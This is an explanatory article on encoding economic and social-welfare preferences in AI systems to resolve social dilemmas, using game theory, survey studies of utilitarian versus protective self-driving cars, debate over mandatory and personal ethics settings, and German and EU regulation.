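# Encoding economic preferences in AI to resolve social dilemmas: self-driving cars and resource allocation

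## Social dilemmas and the preferences a machine can be given

In a social dilemma, the choice that is best for each person leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Drivers who each take the quickest road jam it, and fishing crews who each catch as much as they can deplete the fish stock. The usual remedies are laws, prices and fines, which influence people from outside. AI systems offer another remedy, because a system that drives a car, sets a price or decides who gets a donated kidney acts on some ranking of outcomes, and its designers can choose that ranking. Encoding economic preferences in AI means choosing the ranking deliberately, with the formulas that economists use to describe what people want for themselves and for others.

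### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, ran it as an experiment in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two arrested accomplices who must each confess or stay silent. In the general form of the game, each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives the reward, R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff, S. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

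Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, use T = 90, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 10 in one of their games. For two players, Anna and Ben, the payoffs are these (Anna's first):

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 65, 65 | 10, 90 |
| Anna defects | 90, 10 | 25, 25 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 90 by defecting and 65 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 25 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. Defecting gets her more either way, so she does not need to guess what he will do. Ben faces the same choice, so both defect and each gets 25, although each would have gotten 65 if both had cooperated.

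Real people are less uniform than this. Lu and colleagues reprint results from an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in which 112 subjects made choices for a version where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. With the same payoffs as here, 29 per cent cooperated as first mover. As second mover, 31 per cent cooperated when the first mover had cooperated, giving up 25 points, but only 3 per cent cooperated when the first mover had defected.

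### Public goods and shared resources

With more players, the same structure appears as a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) analyses the standard laboratory version, in which each player receives some money and chooses how much to put in a common pot. For example, four players might have 20 tokens each, with every token in the pot paying 0.4 tokens to each of them. A player then loses 0.6 tokens, after their own return, for each token they contribute, while the group receives 1.6. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. A player who free-rides, enjoying what others' cooperation provides without cooperating, ends with 44 when the other three give everything, and those three end with 24 each. A lone contributor who gives everything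 ends with 8, so the payoffs from free-riding (44), full cooperation (32), no cooperation (20) and contributing alone (8) have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Fehr and Schmidt collected a dozen sets of results from such games, covering 1,042 subjects. In the final round, 73 per cent of them contributed nothing. But when players could pay to fine one another, in an experiment by Fehr and Gächter with groups of four and a return of 0.4, roughly 80 per cent contributed everything in the final round.

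With a shared resource that can be used up, such as a fishery, an aquifer or road space, the temptation is instead to take too much. Suppose each of ten boat owners could add a second boat that earns its owner 10 and costs the other nine a total of 15 in lost catch. Each owner gains by adding a boat, but if all ten do so, each gains 10, loses 15 and ends up worse off by 5.

### Preferences as formulas

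So far we have assumed that each player wants as many points or as much money as possible. A utility function is a formula that makes such an assumption explicit by giving higher scores to more preferred outcomes. The simplest one scores an outcome only by the player's own payoff, and economists call the model agent that maximises the expected value of this function *homo economicus*. A machine needs numerical scores for its calculations, but Endriss (2010) warns in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that such scores imply a good deal of precision. A person may sensibly prefer chocolate to strawberries and strawberries to potatoes without being able to say that one preference is 2.5 times as strong as the other.

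Social preferences give weight to what other people receive. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a form of them, inequality aversion, which for two players reads:

utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself)

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. The weight α measures envy and β measures guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt, and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw away a dollar to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α, because some people in bargaining experiments pay to reduce the earnings of someone who is ahead of them.

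In Anna's game, if Ben cooperates and she defects, she finishes 80 points ahead, and the formula reduces her payoff from 90 to 90 − 80β. If she cooperates too, she gets 65 and there is no gap, so she prefers to cooperate once β exceeds 25/80, or about 0.31. If Ben defects, cooperating would leave her with 10 points, 80 behind him, so envy strengthens her reason to defect. Enough guilt therefore turns the dilemma into a game in which each player wants to match the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

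The players' expectations determine which of the two results occurs. With α and β both at 0.5, Anna needs to be about 79 per cent sure that Ben will cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk. Hashidate (2026) finds a similar dependence on beliefs in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* for plain altruism, in which a player adds a fraction of the other's payoff to their own. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to defect, the same payoffs and the same accurate beliefs about how altruistic people are can support either a cooperative or an uncooperative outcome.

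The evidence on how strong these preferences are is mixed. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from laboratory and field studies that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort. Yet the estimates that Lu and colleagues reprint for van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects put guilt at 0.24, below the 0.31 that Anna would need, and envy at 0.16, which reverses the order that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. (The estimates come from a model with a further moral term, so the comparison with Anna is rough.)

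Almost everyone in a group can also free-ride even when concern for fairness is widespread. In the four-player pot game, Fehr and Schmidt's model implies that anyone with β below 0.6 gives nothing, and that one such player is enough to stop the other three from giving, because they would resent being behind. If players can fine each other, one player who minds inequality enough and can fine others at a low enough cost can keep everyone contributing. So the effect of giving one machine a fair preference depends on who else is playing and what they can do.

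A different kind of model agent, *homo moralis*, weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

### Preferences for a whole group

Anna's formula scores outcomes from her own point of view, even when it includes guilt. A machine that divides food or organs among other people has no share of its own. It needs a social welfare function, which is a formula that ranks outcomes for a whole group based on how well each member does. Suppose a food charity can choose one of three delivery plans for two households, and the numbers measure how much each household benefits.

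| Plan | Household 1 | Household 2 | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Adding up the benefits selects plan A, multiplying them selects plan B, and considering only the household that does worst selects plan C. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) traces the sum to John Harsanyi in 1955, the product to John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950, and the bargaining form of the worst-off rule to Ehud Kalai in 1977.

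The sum has some mathematical support. Harsanyi proved that if a society's ranking obeys the usual axioms of choice under risk, and treats two options as equal whenever every member does, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the sum can favor very unequal outcomes. In Endriss's example, 101 for one person and 0 for another beats 50 each. The worst-off rule can instead sacrifice total benefit. It prefers plan C to plan B, although C gives household 1 four units less and household 2 only one unit more. The product favors balanced outcomes without requiring them, but *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with no welfare makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else does.

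The rules also differ in whether their choice depends on the scale of the scores. Benefit has no natural unit, so household 2 could equally have reported its scores on a scale ten times as large, as 10, 30 and 40. The sum would then select C and the worst-off rule would select A, but the product would still select B. Anyone who encodes a sum or a worst-off rule therefore claims to know how one person's benefit compares with another's.

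Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, express the choice as a single parameter for inequality aversion. At 0, their formula is the plain sum; as the parameter approaches 1, the ranking becomes that of the product; and as it grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts. They asked 2,068 people in the United Kingdom how much a rise in someone's life satisfaction from 9 to 10 on a ten-point scale counts if a rise from 2 to 3 counts as 100. The median answer was 49, and the answers as a whole imply a parameter of 0.48, which selects plan B in the food example.

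The figure of 0.48 is too uncertain to build into a machine without further thought. A fifth of the respondents said the questions made no sense at all to them, and their answers showed no inequality aversion, so Layard and Oparina suspect the figure is too low. They also cite a study of 300 UK adults that used gambles instead of direct questions and found a much stronger aversion. The result depended heavily on the method of elicitation, the economists' term for finding out people's preferences by asking them or watching their choices.

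### Where a preference enters a machine

The most direct way to give a machine a preference is to write a rule. A programmer can specify what a car does when another car tries to merge, or how many points a patient gets for each year on a waiting list. People can read and debate such a rule, but it may fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

A designer can instead specify a reward and leave the system to work out how to behave. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn a higher reward. Any of the formulas above could serve as the reward. For instance, *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training AI assistants, applies the product rule to two parties. It measures social welfare as the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the assistant's.

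The remaining way to give a machine a preference is through training examples. This matters most for language models, AI systems trained on text that answer prompts and can act as decision-making agents. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples to change its behaviour. Lu and colleagues worked out the best moves in simple games under a given utility function, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the reasoning and the answers. It would have been easier to describe the preference in the prompt, as a rule in ordinary language. But they argue that an instruction that works in a prisoner's dilemma may fail in a pricing game, whereas a model that has learned the preference should apply it across settings. Fine-tuning is less transparent, however, because nobody can read the utility function by inspecting the model.

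The routes can overlap. Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers often use the comparisons to train a second model whose scores serve as the reward.

An AI system can have preferences even if its developer didn't deliberately give it any. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that language models asked to allocate resources strongly favoured allocations that produced the largest total, even though these were often severely unequal.

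### Two separate questions

Whether encoding a preference resolves the dilemma depends on which preferences are available and whether the machines can recognise them in each other. Suppose that Anna and Ben each send a machine to play for them and choose its preference. If they can choose only self-interest or unconditional cooperation, Anna earns more with a self-interested machine whatever Ben picks, so the owners face the original dilemma again. Inequality-averse machines do better if each can recognise the other's preference. Two of them can cooperate and earn 65 each. One that meets a self-interested machine defects and earns 25, the same as a self-interested machine would have earned, so its owner loses nothing by choosing it. If the machines cannot recognise each other's preferences, each is again uncertain whether the other will cooperate.

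The other question is whose preference it is, and a design that does well on one question can do badly on the other. If a regulator ordered every machine to cooperate, Anna and Ben would collect 65 each, but the machines would follow neither owner's wishes. Machines that faithfully copied two selfish owners would leave them with 25.

When a machine affects several people who disagree, someone has to combine their preferences into one ranking, score or decision, a step called aggregation. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that training from human feedback largely avoids dealing with this step. It pools everyone's comparisons anonymously, and earlier work they cite found that the resulting models can give minority groups less weight. Collecting each person's preferences separately makes the choice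 of aggregation rule visible, but it also gives people a reason to misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that some rules remove that reason, such as following the preferences of one person drawn at random, though few people would accept that rule for allocating kidneys.

Owners, manufacturers, regulators and bystanders all have some claim to have their preferences count. These claims conflict early in the market for self-driving cars, where a buyer may want other people's cars to minimise deaths but their own car to protect its passengers.

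## Which self-driving car people would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) measured this conflict in six online surveys. They compared utilitarian cars, which minimise deaths in a crash even if their passengers die, with protective cars, which save their passengers whatever the harm to others. In the basic scenario, a car carrying one person comes upon ten pedestrians too late to brake. The car can stay on course and kill the ten, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger.

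The surveys ran between June and November 2015. The 1,928 participants were US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each earned 25 cents. Bonnefon and colleagues excluded the roughly 10 per cent who failed an easy question about the scenario they had just read. They acknowledge that such samples do not necessarily represent the American population.

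### Moral approval

In study one, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill the ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median rating was 85. A smaller share (67 per cent) expected manufacturers to build cars that minimise casualties.

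Approval depended on how many people the sacrifice would save. Study two gave 451 participants versions of the dilemma with 1 to 100 pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but participants clearly preferred the sacrifice when it would save five or more.

In study three, 259 participants imagined themselves in the car alone, with a coworker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car, but the average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 66.

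### Willingness to buy

Study three also asked how likely people were to buy each car, and their answers differed from their moral views. The median likelihood was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the utilitarian car when it would sacrifice the buyer and a family member. Lu and colleagues, who put the same questions to language models, reprint the human averages for the two kinds of companion, but the averages for the utilitarian car are approximate because they read them off a graph.

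| Average answer (0 to 100) | With a coworker | With a family member |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising deaths is the right approach | 66 | 60 |
| Likely to buy the utilitarian car | about 37 | about 27 |
| Likely to buy the protective car | 41 | 46 |

The gap between the two cars is wide when people imagine riding with a family member and narrow when they imagine riding with a coworker. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the same graph as showing a slight preference for the utilitarian car among people who imagined riding alone, and notes that most cars carry only their driver. This weakens the finding less than it might seem, because people usually buy one car for all their trips, and a parent who commutes alone may still choose it with the children in mind.

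In study four, 267 participants divided 100 points among several crash algorithms three times, based on how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of purchase. An algorithm that would save the ten by killing a different pedestrian scored well on all three questions, so participants objected specifically to being the one who dies.

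The 33 points are weaker evidence of dislike than they seem. According to a commentary by Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, participants could choose among a utilitarian car, a protective car and one that picked at random, so 33 points is an even share. The median participant favoured the utilitarian algorithm for other people's cars and was roughly indifferent to it for their own.

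### Support for a legal requirement

The last two studies were about making the sacrifice a legal requirement. In study five, 376 participants considered a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They thought the sacrifice was about equally moral for drivers and algorithms (median 70). They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms, but average support was below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest for algorithms that saved ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

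In study six, 393 participants said how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car with and without a government requirement that it minimise casualties. The median likelihood was 21 with the requirement and 59 without it. Some participants imagined a family member or their own child in the car, but even those who imagined only themselves at risk gave the requirement lukewarm support (confidence interval 36 to 48).

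Bonnefon and colleagues see a paradox in these answers. A law requiring utilitarian cars would save lives in crashes where the car must choose whom to harm. But if the law put buyers off, people would drive ordinary cars for longer, and the extra deaths could outnumber the lives saved.

Whether a law requiring utilitarian programming would save lives overall depends on how many deaths the programming would prevent and how many the law would cause by delaying the switch to self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 per cent of accidents. Suppose that a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, that a complete switch to self-driving cars would cut them to 100, and that utilitarian programming would prevent 10 of those. If the law delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and the programming would take 90 years to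 save as many. The figure of 10 is only a guess, but if crashes that force a car to choose whom to harm are as rare as Bonnefon and colleagues suppose, even a short delay would take years to make up for.

We can't estimate the length of the delay from study six, because a fall from 59 to 21 on a scale of stated likelihood can't be converted into years. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that they measured opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue, so the gap might not last.

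### The crash as a prisoner's dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call the situation a social dilemma without assigning payoffs to it. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses their crash. Suppose that Anna is one of the eleven people involved and is equally likely to be any of them. She has a 1 in 11 chance of being the passenger, in her own car, and a 10 in 11 chance of being a pedestrian in front of somebody else's. Her chances of survival are these:

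| | Other people's cars are utilitarian | Other people's cars are protective |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car is utilitarian | 10/11 | 0 |
| Anna's car is protective | 1 | 1/11 |

If all cars are utilitarian, Anna dies only if she is the passenger, so her chance of survival is 10/11 (R). If all cars are protective, she survives only if she is the passenger, so her chance is 1/11 (P). She always survives if she has a protective car and everyone else has a utilitarian one (T = 1), and always dies if the reverse is true (S = 0). Since T > R > P > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A protective car adds 1/11 to Anna's chance of survival whatever other people drive, but if everyone buys one for that reason, her chance is 1/11 instead of the 10/11 she would have if all cars were utilitarian.

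With one passenger and one pedestrian, R and P would both be 1/2, so nobody would gain from a world of utilitarian cars. This fits the low approval in study two for saving a single pedestrian.

The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each role. But someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks is more likely to be the passenger. If p is a person's chance of being the passenger, R becomes 1 − p and P becomes p, while T and S stay at 1 and 0. Anyone with p above one half is safer when all cars are protective than when all are utilitarian. On self-interest alone, they face no dilemma and have no reason to support a common utilitarian rule.

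It also assumes that people care only about their own survival. A utilitarian car would sacrifice Anna to save ten strangers, so she should want one if she values each stranger's life at more than a tenth of her own. That threshold is low, and many people who preferred the protective car would probably say they meet it.

In study three, there were twenty pedestrians whenever a second person was in the car. If Anna's companion is a coworker whom she values like any stranger, the threshold falls to about a twentieth, and the utilitarian car should appeal to her more than when she rides alone. But participants seem to have found it slightly less appealing with a companion. People may feel responsible for whoever is in their car, and a count of lives leaves that out.

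Finally, the payoffs apply only once such a crash is under way. If these crashes almost never happen, the extra 1/11 is worth very little over the life of a car. A buyer who thought only about survival would care far more about how well the car avoids ordinary accidents. Bonnefon and colleagues expect the public to give these rare cases a lot of weight anyway, because they are emotionally striking.

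### How wording changes the answers

Participants in the six surveys did not actually buy cars, and their answers depended heavily on how researchers described the crash. The 2017 commentary objects that some scenarios told participants to imagine themselves only as the passenger, although car buyers are also pedestrians. Owning a car that prioritizes its passengers does not protect someone on foot from other people's cars that do the same.

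In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik tested the objection in three online experiments with 300 participants each. Some participants read a version of the original scenario with themselves as the passenger. Others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In two of the experiments, further groups read about a stranger in the same positions. Everyone in those two experiments then divided a budget of £50,000 between a utilitarian car and a protective one. The table gives the amount for the utilitarian car minus the amount for the protective car.

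| | Passenger only | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, participant in the scenario | −£10,040 | +£30,027 |
| First experiment, stranger in the scenario | +£10,640 | +£32,813 |
| Repeat, participant in the scenario | −£5,973 | +£28,360 |
| Repeat, stranger in the scenario | +£11,307 | +£30,813 |

The left-hand column reproduces Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people put more money on the protective car for themselves and more on the utilitarian car when a stranger was in the scenario. But mentioning the pedestrian's position shifted participants' own spending by about £40,000 in the first experiment and £34,000 in the repeat, and the gap between self and stranger disappeared.

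Martin and colleagues recognise that the budget was flawed because participants had to spend all of it, so nobody could refuse to buy. Their remaining experiment therefore asked participants to rate their willingness to buy each car separately. On a ten-point scale, the utilitarian car scored 1.09 points below the protective one under the passenger-only wording, but 2.86 points above it when the wording described both positions. This time a family member's presence did not significantly affect willingness to buy, but it did affect moral judgement under the passenger-only wording, where participants with a relative aboard rated the protective car as more appropriate. Unlike the people in study three, those participants had no conflict between their moral judgement and what they were willing to buy.

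Martin and colleagues conclude that utilitarian cars need not put buyers off and recommend that manufacturers present both positions in their safety information. The results show that stated demand is easy to change, but it is less clear that they remove the dilemma.

The new wording describes one car and one programme, and the participant might be inside the car or in front of it. This encourages participants to compare a world where all cars are utilitarian with one where all are protective. Anna's chances of survival in these worlds are 10/11 and 1/11. But a real buyer chooses only her own car. Anna's car will not run her over while she is out walking, so its programming affects her survival only when she is inside it, and in that case the protective car is always better for her. She could take the pedestrian's position fully into account, want everyone else to drive a utilitarian car,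 and still gain by buying a protective one.

The wording fits a question about a law much better, because a law covers all cars at once. Martin and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2019) that asked such a question and stated the odds. Participants had a 9 in 10 chance of surviving if the law required the car to swerve and a 1 in 10 chance if it required the car to stay on course. When asked to answer purely from self-interest, they tended to choose swerving, and their later moral judgements followed that choice. The weak support for a requirement in studies five and six may therefore be partly due to the passenger's point of view. Martin and colleagues did not test this, since they asked about morality, spending, buying and riding but not regulation.

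### Simulated driving and smaller risks

Other researchers have studied driving decisions instead of purchases. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car and had them choose whom to hit, including one condition that involved self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared as many of the virtual figures as they could, and other features of the scene had limited influence. However, a simulated death does the driver no harm, and participants were not choosing a car to own. The experiment therefore supports the moral part of the 2016 finding but provides little evidence about the part on buying.

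It is also unusual to ask a buyer to accept certain death. In ordinary traffic, a car shifts small risks between road users, for instance when it leaves a cyclist more or less room. Krügel reports a representative survey in Germany in which people chose a self-driving car's manoeuvres using an interactive picture of traffic situations. They were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the dilemma may be milder when it involves only risks and not certain death.

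If every outcome in Anna's table became a thousand times less likely, the four payoffs would keep the same order and a protective car would still be her best choice. But she may care less about the difference between them. Many people who would refuse to die for ten strangers often accept small risks for others, so the surveys that ask about certain death could overstate how many buyers would insist on a protective car.

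### Hiring a car instead of buying one

Robotaxis are self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. The company that runs the fleet, rather than the passenger, chooses how the cars are programmed, and it uses one rule for many cars. Its customers also encounter those cars when they are on foot.

This gives the company a reason to cooperate that a single car owner lacks. Under the assumptions of Anna's calculation, a company that switches its fleet from protective to utilitarian lowers its customers' chance of survival by 1/11, because they might be the passenger. But it raises that chance by 10/11 times its share of the cars on the road, because they might be a pedestrian. If it runs 30 per cent of the cars, its customers lose 1/11 and gain 3/11. The switch makes them safer overall whenever the company runs more than a tenth of the cars.

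But people can benefit from a utilitarian fleet without riding in it. Anna could ride with a protective competitor and still be safer on foot because of the utilitarian cars. If enough passengers did this, the utilitarian company would lose business, and the dilemma would return as competition between fleets. It would disappear only if one company served the whole city or all companies followed the same rule. Even a company without competitors would earn money only from its passengers, which could tempt it to favour them over pedestrians.

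Martin and colleagues asked about riding as well as buying, which gives some evidence of how passengers might choose. With the passenger-only wording, the utilitarian car scored 1.27 points below the protective one for riding, close to the 1.09 points for buying. When the wording described both positions, the utilitarian car scored 2.90 points higher than the protective one for riding. So the preference does not seem to depend on ownership. But the question left out fares and waiting times, which might matter more to someone choosing a ride than a tiny difference in risk. Passengers also need to know how each company's cars would behave in a crash before they can act on the preference.

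## One crash rule for every car, or a setting for each owner

A government could require the same crash programme in every car, or it could let each owner choose. In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller called these options a mandatory and a personal ethics setting, and argued for the mandatory one. They accepted that people seem unwilling to use a car that might sacrifice them, but claimed that such a car would still be in people's interest if everyone had one.

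### The argument for a mandatory setting

A personal setting has an obvious attraction. People disagree about what a car should do in a crash, and neither the state nor a manufacturer has clear authority to decide for them. Gogoll and Müller's reply appeals to self-interest and runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone on the road could be the person a car saves or the person it hits.
2. Whatever settings other people choose, an owner is safer in a car that protects its own passengers.
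3. If all owners choose that setting, each of them is more likely to die than if all cars minimised deaths.
4. No owner can fix this alone, because someone who gives up the protective setting takes on extra risk and gets nothing in return.
5. A rule that binds every car does fix it, so each person has a selfish reason to accept one.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) summarises the argument as implying that cars should sometimes sacrifice their drivers to save more people.

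*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the argument, gives Gogoll and Müller's example of three people in two cars, with one person in one car and two in the other. Each person is equally likely to be in any seat. In a crash, the people in one of the cars must die. If both cars follow a common rule to minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own passengers, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, because the people in either car may die. Each person's chance of dying is therefore 1/3 under the common rule and 1/2 without it.

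The third and fifth premises need only these two numbers, but the second and fourth also depend on what happens when one person's setting differs from everyone else's. Suppose that chance decides which car controls the outcome, and that Anna's setting governs whichever car she is in. Her chances of dying are then:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
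| Anna's car protects its passengers | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The protective setting lowers her risk by 1/6 in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma between cars, like the earlier one between a car and pedestrians.

As in the earlier calculation, the result depends on everyone being equally likely to be in each position. Under the common rule, the person travelling alone always dies, so someone who expects to be the lone traveller in more than half of such crashes is safer without it. Gogoll and Müller noted that their rule might encourage people to share cars, or even to pay others to ride with them, though they thought such payments very unlikely.

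Car makers could in theory agree on a common setting without a law. Gogoll and Müller doubted that they would, because car makers are spread around the world and their customers don't want to buy cars with such a setting.

### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger choose with a three-position knob. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its passengers to save others. In the egoistic position, it sacrifices others to save its passengers, and in the impartial position it minimises deaths. The knob only matters when a passenger's life is at stake. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it minimises deaths whatever the setting.

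Their main reason is legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who causes harm to escape an immediate danger. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians may be able to use it if swerving would have killed the driver. But a programmer who programs the same choice into a car is not in danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would justify programming a car to kill many people to save one. With a knob, the passenger whose life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence may apply. The passenger could still have to pay damages.

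The outcome of a real crash is uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a version with a sliding scale. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and picks the action with the lower weighted risk. The cases below use Contissa and colleagues' numbers.

| Weight on passenger | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Comparison | The car |
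|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 against 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 against 0.28 | goes straight |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 against 0.05 | goes straight |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 against 0.01 | goes straight |

In the last case, the car is certain to kill a pedestrian, although swerving would probably kill nobody. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse a passenger who chose such a setting. They want regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and they would also hold the manufacturer liable if the knob allowed an illegal choice.

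The knob does not solve the problem Gogoll and Müller describe, since Anna still gains by turning it towards herself. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, and a high enough premium could change her mind. In the three-person example, the protective setting lowers Anna's chance of dying by 1/6 and raises the combined risk of the other two people by 1/3. If her premium covered that added risk in full, she would choose the protective setting only if she valued her own life at more than twice what the insurer pays for a stranger's death. Many people probably value their lives that highly, so premiums alone may not be enough to deter them.

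A legal limit on the knob would be more reliable, and it would combine the two approaches by letting owners choose within a mandatory range. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) also argues for a hybrid, drawing on research into how the presentation of options affects what people choose. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether mandatory or personal. But when a crash is unavoidable, whatever a car without an explicit setting does will still favour some people over others.

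### Whether people would agree to the rule

Gogoll and Müller argue that people have a reason to accept a common rule, though the surveys described earlier suggest that most people would not actually accept it. But the survey participants mostly imagined themselves as passengers, whereas Gogoll and Müller's argument concerns what people would choose if they might be anyone on the road.

The philosopher John Rawls called this position the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested its effect in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. One was the self-driving car experiment mentioned earlier, in which participants had a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. Those who first reasoned from behind the veil were more in favour of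 a law requiring cars to minimise deaths than those who had not. Huang and colleagues found the same difference in a medical dilemma and in real donations to charity, and report that neither probabilistic reasoning nor ordinary perspective-taking explains it.

Critics have objected to the odds because a person who is nine times as likely to be a pedestrian can favour the pedestrians out of selfishness, as Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*. This is a fair complaint about an experiment on impartial morality. It matters much less for Gogoll and Müller's claim that selfish people would choose the rule if they had an equal chance of being anyone involved, which is 1 in 10 in a crash with ten people.

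A bigger problem for their argument is that real voters and car buyers know roughly who they are. Bruno and colleagues tested how much this matters in two studies. In the first, 239 Italian participants judged a crash without knowing their own position, then with equal odds of being each person, and finally knowing whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. Personal involvement made participants less utilitarian. The order in which they learned these facts also seemed to affect their judgements, so part of the veil's effect may depend on when people think about it.

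When scientists at Google DeepMind asked people to choose principles for an AI system from behind the veil of ignorance, participants tended to prioritise the worst-off rather than the largest total benefit, as Dolan (2023) reports in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*. Rawls expected people to choose this way, whereas the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise average welfare.

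An example from Contissa and colleagues helps to explain why Harsanyi's approach may suit crashes better than a worst-off rule. A car can go straight, with a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. If being worst off means facing the highest risk, a worst-off rule makes the car swerve, since 60 per cent is lower than 90. But behind the veil of ignorance, someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 22.5 per cent chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 45 per cent chance if it swerves. Contissa and colleagues therefore find swerving counterintuitive. They are less sure when the harms differ in severity, such as when the choice is between one person losing the use of both legs and three people each losing the use of one. The veil therefore supports counting victims most clearly when everyone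 faces the same harm.

### What lawmakers chose

Legislators have mostly avoided the question of how many lives a car should save, and have concentrated on what it must not consider. In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on automated driving held that human life takes priority over property and animals. It rejected any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, but that setting victims off against one another was not. It also said that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which seems to exclude the knob's egoistic position in at least some crashes. The Commission considered a true choice between one life and another too dependent on the circumstances to standardise.

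Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 made part of this binding. A car's accident-avoidance system must give the protection of human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh the people at risk by their personal characteristics. These requirements still apply in 2026, but the act does not specify whether a car should save five people instead of one, or a pedestrian instead of its passenger. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, therefore writes of the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

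An expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. It treated crash dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management and asked that cars give cyclists and pedestrians protection similar to that of other road users. The recommendations are still only advice in 2026, but the EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles is binding. It includes a ban like Germany's on weighing personal characteristics, and adds that cars must not put the lives of people inside above those of people outside. The added rule forbids the protective car, which brings the regulation closer to what Gogoll and Müller wanted, but the regulation also leaves open whether the number of people at risk should count.

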